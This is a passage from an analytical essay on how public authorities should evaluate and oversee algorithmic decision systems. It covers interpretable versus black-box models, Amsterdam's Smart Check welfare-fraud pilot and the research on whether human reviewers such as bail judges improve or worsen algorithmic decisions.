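Agreement between clinicians and the system is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that licensed clinicians had agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations. The figure does not show who was right in the remaining cases, or whether the clinicians would have chosen the same treatment without first seeing the recommendation. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes a proposal from Doctronic, a company that runs an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions. Doctronic reports that its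 AI and clinicians gave the same leading diagnosis in 81 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI superior in 36.1 percent of them. Some disagreements were therefore probably the clinicians' errors, and counting every disagreement against the AI would have underrated it.

Before an authority stops approving each output in advance, it should estimate e by having officials decide many cases without seeing the system's answer, then asking a separate panel to settle the cases where they and the system disagree. It can estimate c by planting files with known mistakes among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch, and w by planting files with known correct outputs. The authority can then calculate whether review is helping, giving more weight to errors that do more harm. It may well find that it can stop reviewing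 approvals long before it can stop reviewing refusals.

An authority that wants to move from checking every case afterwards to checking a sample needs different evidence. The full checks should have found few mistakes, and the authority should have been able to undo those it found before they did lasting damage. The sample must also be able to reveal both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. ASCO AI in Oncology describes Nolla's weekly sample as consisting of prescriptions that the system issued, so it would not include a patient whom the system wrongly turned away. Doctronic must report to the state each month how often physicians agreed with its AI's decisions, with separate rates for the renewals it accepted and those it denied, along with complaints. The company must also report any harm to patients that it learns of. A benefits authority would likewise have to check some claims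 that its model did not flag, to find the errors that the model missed.

Some measures should not count towards the next stage. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that Doctronic's required benchmarks include patient satisfaction and the time it takes to renew a prescription. Those are worth knowing, but a renewal can be fast and satisfy the patient even when the drug is wrong.

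The authority should also decide in advance what would return the system to an earlier stage. Two obvious triggers are a new version of the model, since the evidence was about the old one, and a rise in successful appeals. But by then the authority may have reassigned the officials who used to do the checking, and those who remain may have lost the skill through lack of practice. To prevent this, it would need to keep some officials deciding cases themselves, even in years when the system performed better than they did.

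## How to tell whether a system decides better than officials

An authority that keeps some officials deciding cases themselves can compare their decisions with the system's. According to the second premise of the argument from better performance, some systems will make better decisions than officials. If only black boxes could do so, an authority would have to choose between better decisions and decisions it can explain.

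### Whether opacity buys accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim was mainly about structured data, such as tables with columns for age and income. She argued that if such data is well prepared, neural networks and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. A readable model can even be more accurate, because analysts can see its mistakes and repair the data. Rudin had helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions by much more.

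Her best-known example is COMPAS, the commercial system whose score the judge saw before sentencing Eric Loomis. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS had learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Florida data, COMPAS and the three rules had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. The rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of at least one error.

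But COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if its maker published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret, expensive system may predict no better than a free one. It provides little evidence about what complexity can achieve, and none about whether either model predicts better than a judge.

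Later studies have compared more methods. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested recent additive models, which give each fact its own curve, against black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability. The 2026 paper itself compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and included no black boxes. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether to flag a claim, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would suit it. An authority disappointed by one glass-box model should therefore try several others before giving up on the type.

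The newest black boxes have weakened Rudin's case, though. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a running competition between methods for tables of data. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means that a method should win 91 percent of the time. *TabAbax* (2026) published the ratings of 99 entries on 51 datasets in November 2026, among them these:

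| Method | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best entry's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Black box | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Black box | 1,336 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Glass box | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest, tuned | Black box | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | Glass box | 949 | 35% |

XGBoost builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Kumo-Tabular and most of its closest rivals are tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables before making predictions about a new one. These models have moved up the rankings quickly. A neural network called RealMLP topped one of the rankings in the 2025 paper, but by November 2026 it was in 21st place.

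The explainable boosting machine, a glass box, still beats the random forest. It should lose to XGBoost on about two datasets out of three and to Kumo-Tabular on nearly all of them. But Elo ratings reflect only how often a method wins, and a method can win often by small margins. The last column gives a better idea of the margins, but its "error" is not the share of people the model gets wrong.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an additive model. Given one random case that has the predicted outcome and another that does not, the black box scores the first higher 91.7 percent of the time, and the additive model 90 percent. This difference of 1.7 pairs in a hundred sounds much larger when it is expressed as a 17 percent reduction in wrongly ordered pairs. An authority cannot work out from either figure how many tenants it would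 wrongly investigate. To find out, it has to choose a threshold for flagging tenants and count how many are wrongly flagged.

The same paper disagrees with Rudin and concludes that one can keep the accurate black box, explain it afterwards and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown. But it compares explanations averaged over whole datasets, so a particular claimant could still be given the wrong reason even if the average gap is small.

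The glass-box systems that score best are not always readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that explainable boosting machines often learn such jagged patterns for pairs of facts that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know about the subject. He restricted each pair to a simple shape and came close to the accuracy of the more complicated models, although he tested only six datasets. *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network, matched the black boxes on some tabular datasets and fell slightly behind XGBoost on others. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

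The case for black boxes is much stronger with text and images. Rystrøm and colleagues think the main advantage of black boxes is in handling this kind of unstructured data, which simpler models struggle with. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that neural networks generally perform best when data is plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks designers can make those systems somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy.

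A benefits office receives claim forms that fit in a table, along with doctors' letters written as free text. It could use a black box to find the dates in a letter, since an official can check them against the page. A glass box could then work out what those dates imply for the claim.

Rudin also proposed that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The 2026 ratings make that proposal more useful, because the accuracy gap now depends so much on the task and on which black box the authority is considering.

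### What counts as a better decision

These comparisons all rely on datasets that include the right answers. A benefits authority often has no such column.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of an authority's 10,000 claims, and investigators find that 300 of the flagged claims are wrong. The authority then knows that 30 percent of the flags were correct, but not how many wrong claims the model missed, because nobody investigated the other 9,000. If 180 of those are wrong, the model flagged 63 percent of all the wrong claims, but if 900 are wrong, it flagged only 25 percent.

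Old case files record outcomes only for claims that officials chose to investigate, so they cannot show whether the model is right about a claim that officials would have left alone. Similarly, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. Random checks of unflagged claims can supply the missing outcomes, but they inconvenience people nobody suspects, so they should be as light as possible.

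Even a recorded outcome may be a substitute for the one that matters. The three rules from Florida predict arrest. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the police sometimes arrest innocent people, so a model could predict arrests very well but reoffending rather badly. Past decisions are a worse substitute if the aim is to decide better than the officials who made them, because a model scored against those decisions can get a perfect score only by copying every mistake.

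A system can make fewer errors than officials overall and still make more errors about a minority. Suppose officials decide 93 percent of cases correctly, whoever the claimant is, and a system decides 95 percent correctly. The system might be right about 97 percent of claimants with one regular job but only 77 percent of those with irregular work, who make up a tenth of all claimants. People with irregular work would then face a 23 percent risk of error instead of 7 percent. Glass-box systems may be more prone to this. Rystrøm and colleagues explain that the easiest way for a model of limited complexity to perform acceptably is often to fit the majority and ignore unusual cases. They think this helps explain why some administrators choose black boxes.

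A system can also pass its tests and then fail when circumstances change. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. Such a clue can work well in one hospital and fail in the next. Similarly, a benefits model might learn that late reports go with overpayments while claimants report changes by post. If the authority then moves reporting to a website that keeps crashing, a late report will mean something else. Officials who hear about the crashes can allow for them at once, but the model can't until somebody retrains or adjusts it.

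Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Two conscientious officials could read the same medical file and disagree about whether a child's illness is "serious, chronic or long-term", which the Danish law on compensation requires it to be. An authority might ask a panel of three to settle such cases and treat the majority view as correct. Every official who sides with the minority then makes an "error". A system that has learned to predict the majority view will beat the average official on this test even if its judgement is no better than theirs.

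The authority can still count the mistakes that everyone would recognise, such as a misread date, a repealed rule or an overlooked letter from a hospital. It can also check whether the system treats similar cases alike. If the system does better than officials on both, the authority can fairly say that it makes fewer such mistakes and is more consistent. It would need a further argument to claim that the system is better at deciding which illnesses are serious.

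### The same mistake in every file

Two ways of deciding can have the same error rate and do very different damage. Suppose a thousand officials decide 100,000 cases and get 5 percent of them wrong, and a single system decides the same cases and also makes 5,000 errors. The officials make their errors for many different reasons, while the system might make nearly all of its errors about people who have two part-time jobs.

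Suppose officials and the system each decide 5% of cases wrongly. If the officials' errors were independent, someone who applied three times and met a different official each time would have a one in 8,000 chance (0.05³) of getting a wrong decision every time. The system would repeat its error until the person's file or the model changed, so the chance would be about one in 20. An algorithm's errors can also affect very large numbers of people. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and lists the case among the failures of state benefit algorithms.

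The contrast is less sharp in practice, because officials are not independent of each other. They follow the same guidance, learn from the same colleagues and may share the same prejudices. Once somebody spots the pattern, a system's repeated errors are also quicker to correct than those of a thousand officials. The harm from a shared error therefore depends on how soon somebody notices it. An authority that compares a system with its officials should report where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

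### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into most of these problems with a model it had taken great care to make explainable and fair. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers did this screening at the time, and according to one of the city's policy advisers, more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators could demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

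According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city chose an explainable boosting machine over more opaque models. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. The model sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

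The designers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports of its own tests of the model, reports that more than half of these records were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the wider population. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The training data therefore had missing outcomes and a proxy target.

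The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data-protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected. Its criticism led the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the project, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

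For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Whether it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants in general depended on the question, as Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show:

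| Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| What share of applicants did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of all applicants did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| What share of those with nothing to investigate did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| What share of its flags were wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The reason can be worked out from the table, where about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating, but only 47 percent of the Dutch. When those shares differ, a model that makes mistakes cannot perform equally for both groups on every measure. The difference in labels might also be partly an error. If investigators had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the last three measures would not reveal it, because they count the investigators' labels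 as correct. The first measure counts only flags, so it cannot show whether the applicants deserved them.

The city chose the second measure, so that each group would bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. It then reweighted the training data. Among applicants whose files had deserved investigation, the designers gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the opposite among applicants whose files had not deserved it. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city was not checking, grew.

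Internal tests now suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city said the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. Its bias had also changed direction. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag a Dutch national than a foreigner. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

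The pilot was a weaker test than its outcome suggests. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center, however, says a person also reviewed each application. The numbers were also small. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 out of 800 men (invented figures), a rate 22 percent higher for women would mean 98 out of 800, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The project's manager wanted another twelve months of testing, which might have settled the matter but would also have meant more wrongful investigations. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

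Glass-box design helped outsiders. The city gave journalists several versions of the model, and they could see how it would score an imaginary applicant. But people found the biases only by counting wrongful flags group by group, which they could also have done with a black box. Being able to read the model also didn't explain what went wrong in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold too low after training the model on data with far too many suspicious cases, and says that raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

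This limits Rudin's argument that readable models let analysts improve their data. The engineers in New York could eventually learn whether a cable had failed, but Amsterdam's analysts could read every curve in their model and still not know which of the old labels were right. The pilot gives no reason to think a black box would have done better, since it would have learned from the same labels.

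Unlike most authorities, the city measured its caseworkers' bias before replacing them. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. After the pilot, the city went back to their screening without correcting for either bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that this was also a decision.

### Language models in administrative work

Smart Check produced one score for one purpose, which made its mistakes fairly easy to count. A language-model agent that handles a whole claim is harder to assess. It might search three databases, find that the tenancy agreement is missing, request it, read it, apply the rules and write to the claimant. If a claim took five steps, and the agent did each correctly 97 percent of the time with no errors caught, it would get about 86 percent of claims right (0.97⁵).

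Drawing on an earlier survey, Rystrøm and colleagues concluded in their 2026 typology of public algorithms that no existing evaluation accurately measures what AI agents can do in administrative work. For that survey, *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,304 papers on tests for agents, with the help of a language model whose classifications experts had validated. They argued that a test useful to government should consist of realistic tasks, link them as an actual procedure does, come from public-sector work, and report cost and fairness as well as success. Some tests met several of these criteria, including AgentsCourt, which deals with judicial decisions, but none met them all. The widest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in what the tests measured.

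The demand for linked tasks reflects how earlier systems failed. According to research cited in the survey, the Michigan and Dutch benefit scandals happened because too much attention went to the moment of decision and too little to the steps before and after it. A test would repeat that mistake if the agent were given a complete file and had only to decide whether the claimant qualifies.

A newer test, *MÖVE* (June 2026), fills part of the gap. It rates language models for German public authorities on summarising documents, answering questions and extracting topics. It also covers invented facts, transparency and political values, which makes it more useful to a ministry than a general ranking. But it leaves out agents and complete systems, so it does not overturn the survey's conclusion. Even very good results on all three tasks would not show whether a model decides claims correctly.

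Language models may already do parts of this work better than officials, and the lack of a suitable test is not evidence that they do it badly. An authority could test this by giving an agent and a group of officials the same closed cases in their original state, with the tenancy agreement still missing from some files, and counting how often each asks for it before refusing the claim.

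## Whether human review improves a reliable system's decisions

According to the third premise of the argument from better performance, if an authority has shown that its system makes fewer mistakes than its officials, officials who interfere with the system will spoil more decisions than they correct. Researchers have tested this on volunteers in laboratories and on judges and other officials at work.

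### Why monitoring is difficult

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than people, and then ask people to check that the machine does it properly. Her work and later research on pilots, ships' crews and drivers point to four difficulties.

An official reviewing a system's decision cannot redo a calculation that weighs thousands of facts, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If her own judgement were good enough for that, the authority might not have needed the system.

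Human attention is also limited, and even a highly motivated person cannot watch for a rare fault for much more than half an hour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

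Misplaced trust leads to automation complacency and can also lead to automation bias, in which people follow a system against the evidence in front of them or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

Finally, skill fades without practice, so an official who has not decided a claim herself for two years will be worse at recognising a bad decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect AI agents to add to this problem. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve, which they call "approval fatigue".

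These difficulties explain why review might be useless. For the third premise to be true, reviewers must also intervene and choose badly.

### What happens in the laboratory

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed the same task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

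The result that bears most directly on the premise comes from tasks where the AI alone beat people alone. There, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with leaving the AI to itself. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
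|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone made 27 mistakes and the people it advised made 31, so they would have made four fewer by copying its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. The break-even formula shows that reviewers can in theory improve a system that is more accurate than they are, but these participants did not know when to accept its answers.

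In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The pattern held in this almost entirely new set of studies. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure rests on much less evidence than the 0.53.

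These experiments differ slightly from case review. In more than 95 percent of the arrangements in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. An official reviewing a flag sees a decision that will stand unless she acts, so she may intervene less than a volunteer who has to enter an answer every time. She can also ask a claimant for further evidence, such as a payslip, while someone judging a hotel review from its text cannot call the hotel.

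How people and AI share the work also seems to matter. The 2026 analysis compared the two working together with the better of the two alone, and found better results where they had some division of labour, such as handling different parts of a task. This association doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it fits the earlier proposal to give machines and border officers separate tasks.

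### Judges who override scores

Real officials have more at stake than volunteers and often know more about the case, but the largest of the field studies still supports the premise. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and by law may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. For each defendant, they received risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 18 percent of all recommendations and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

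A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them rearrested, however well she chooses. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many people would have been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

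By this measure, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more of the other defendants who looked low-risk.

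Although the average judge had about 600 cases, most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably who was good. This makes it hard for an authority to keep its best reviewers and let the system overrule the rest. A benefits office would have the same trouble assessing an official who overturns only a few flags a month.

The main evidence on the other side is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed about 1,900 bail hearings. In a random selection, the judge received scores and a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the defendant without a deposit. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it a little more often, but did not significantly improve the decisions. Automatically following the recommendations would have led to worse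 decisions, mainly by demanding cash from people who would have caused no trouble.

The two results can be reconciled because the studies measure different things. The Dane County study counts every unnecessary demand for cash as a mistake, so a harsh tool scores badly. The study of 62 judges holds the release rate fixed, so it compares only skill at telling defendants apart. The tools and the courts also differed. The Dane County tool was not the better decision-maker to begin with, so that case is more a warning about the second premise than a refutation of the third. An authority cannot assume that either result applies to it and has to test its own system with its own officials.

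A recommendation also affects the person who is supposed to check it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 40 percent. Whoever decides which scores produce a recommendation therefore has some influence over the reviewers.

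Holding reviewers accountable has reduced automation bias in some experiments, but elections do not seem to make judges more careful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Missed hearings and rearrests barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behaviour. Under this kind of pressure, officials may learn to avoid blame, which is easier than spotting errors.

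### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

Human review has worsened racial bias in some American courts, though authorities often present it as a protection against biased systems. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research on Kentucky, which introduced a risk tool as part of a bail reform. Judges there ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and the racial gap in releases widened. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score. But the Virginia tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges limited that harm by departing from its recommendations.

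Laboratory results are also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an experiment in which an algorithm's advice reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants. But among high-risk defendants, the advice affected the two groups differently.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow advice selectively. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whatever its source. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had happened shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If that is the reason,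 officials may become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied how hotline staff in Allegheny County handled calls about child abuse and neglect when the county's screening tool showed them erroneous scores. The staff overrode many of the errors. A wrong score for a family can contradict what the caller has just said, which gives the worker a reason to doubt it.

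Discrimination usually leaves no such clue in a single file. In Amsterdam, an official looking at one application could not have seen that Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often. A reviewer also needs to know which kind of unfairness to look for. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer who protects job applicants' rights should apply EU discrimination law and need not accept the developer's statistical measure of fairness. That law relies heavily on context and judges' intuition, so it can be hard to say whether a reviewer has corrected a bias or introduced one.

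### Whether explanations help reviewers

Many people hope that explanations would solve these problems by showing reviewers when the system has gone wrong. The philosopher Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, uses this hope to challenge those who say that an opaque system is acceptable as long as it is accurate. His argument accepts their view that outcomes are what count:

1. What matters is whether the final decision is right, and in high-stakes cases a person usually makes it.
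2. A more accurate system improves that person's decisions only if they can tell when to defer to it.
3. People often cannot tell this when the system is opaque.
4. So an accurate but opaque system may leave final decisions no better, or make them worse.
5. Good explanations would help people tell when to defer, so anyone who cares about outcomes has a reason to want them.

Much evidence suggests that people defer at the wrong times. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and then saw the answer of a system that was right 86 percent of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases. In another experiment, people agreed with a system 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate.

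People can also defer too much. In one study, 181 professional recruiters received AI advice on 44 job candidates. Those advised by a system that was 85 percent accurate chose worse, and spent less time on the task, than those whose system was 75 percent accurate. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), also a study of recruiting, notes that experienced recruiters benefited from the less accurate system but did worse than inexperienced ones with the more accurate one. The finding that a more accurate system led to worse final choices is the best support for Buijsman's fourth step.

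In several experiments, people saw which facts counted most in a model's output, or which changes would have reversed it, but their decisions improved little or not at all. In some studies, explanations made people trust wrong answers more, and in one, explanations increased trust even though they had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Using a glass-box system does not necessarily solve this. In another experiment, participants who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

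Buijsman replies that most of these experiments did not test understanding. Participants who received explanations were usually no better at predicting what the system would do, so the explanations had not helped them understand it. This is a fair criticism of the explanation methods, so an authority that buys one today cannot expect it to improve its reviewers.

His positive evidence comes from explanations designed for a particular task. In a few studies, explanations that made an answer easier to check reduced blind reliance and improved results. In an experiment with reasoning puzzles, people who received only a chatbot's answers kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped, and explanations seemed to make this less likely. The large surveys have conflicting results. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis,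 people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but the experiments may also have differed in other ways.

The successful cases suggest that making a system's output easy to check matters more than explaining how the model works. An official who reads that an income mismatch added 11.5 points to a claimant's score learns how the system calculated the score. If the screen instead shows her the March payslip beside the income declared for March, she can see within seconds whether they match. That display would help her even if the system were a black box.

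If officials make an accurate system's decisions worse because they cannot tell when to defer to it, as in Buijsman's fourth step, an authority could give them explanations, but it could also stop asking them to review the decisions. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better final decisions, its outcomes are no reason to reject it. He recommends avoiding systems that make the decision and leave a person to check it. He would instead use AI for supporting tasks, so that the official can explain the final decision without referring to the system.

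### Green's case against oversight policies

If reviewers are this unreliable, laws that depend on them may do more harm than good. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed officials' discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument can be put in three steps:

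1. These policies let authorities use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees individual decisions.
2. Most evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. So the policies make flawed systems look safe without correcting them, and move the blame from those who chose the system to the officials who operate it.

In one of his examples, Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial-recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called the investigation sloppy. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not decided that the department would use the system.

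Green also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* judgment, which allowed judges to see a risk score so long as it did not determine the sentence. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show it to judges if it may not change any.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a high-stakes system in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the use should not be banned outright, that the decision suits an algorithm, and that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show that the oversight works, by testing it on volunteers and then on practitioners, and by monitoring overrides once the system is running. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. But Green thinks too much human involvement could make the results worse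 when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

One reply is that oversight fails because authorities design it badly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers need the knowledge to recognise a problem, the power to act on it, and enough time. They divide oversight into layers. A radiologist might correct one AI-written report, a developer might notice that the system is getting worse over many reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain it. Green could accept most of this, because he defines human oversight as judging a specific prediction when the algorithm makes it. There is little evidence yet that reviewers who follow the framework catch more errors.

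A stronger reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green's second step suggests. Some bail judges beat the algorithm, the Dane County judge did better than the tool, and hotline staff corrected many wrong scores. But Green's proposal requires only the weaker claim that nobody should assume review works without testing it. These exceptions support that claim because the success of review depended on the people and the tool.

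His third step has less support. He shows that officials and companies have used human oversight to defend questionable systems, but not how many of those systems authorities would have abandoned without that defence. Requiring tests and public approval also takes time, during which officials might keep making worse decisions by themselves. Green answers that rejecting an algorithm does not mean doing nothing, because an agency can reform its work in other ways. That is true, but an understaffed agency may have no better reform ready.

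### Which forms of control the evidence tells against

The evidence is strongest against having officials check every output of a system that makes better decisions than they do, when they have the same file and little time for each case. They are likely to miss many of the system's errors and may well add their own. The argument against review is weaker where officials can obtain information the system lacks, as the best judges apparently did. An authority that keeps case review should therefore direct it to such cases and give officials time to ask questions. It should also measure whether their overrides improve decisions, because a high override rate could reflect either careful review or bad judgement.

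Appeals are largely untested. Green doubts that they help much, since they burden people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to challenge a decision. That is a good reason to make appeals easier. He also expects the official who hears an appeal to be as bad at judging the algorithm as any other reviewer. This overlooks the new evidence that claimants can bring, such as a receipt, which an official can check without guessing whether the algorithm is right. Few of the experiments gave participants evidence of that kind.

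These studies also do not show that people are bad at supervising a system. They measured decisions about one defendant or one hotel review at a time, while a supervisor looks for patterns across thousands of cases. The difficulties Bainbridge described still apply to her. She can grow complacent after years of good results, and she needs officials who have kept up the skill of deciding cases to tell her which results are wrong. But she does not have to judge each claim better than the system does, because she can test it on a sample of claims that officials decide without seeing its answers.

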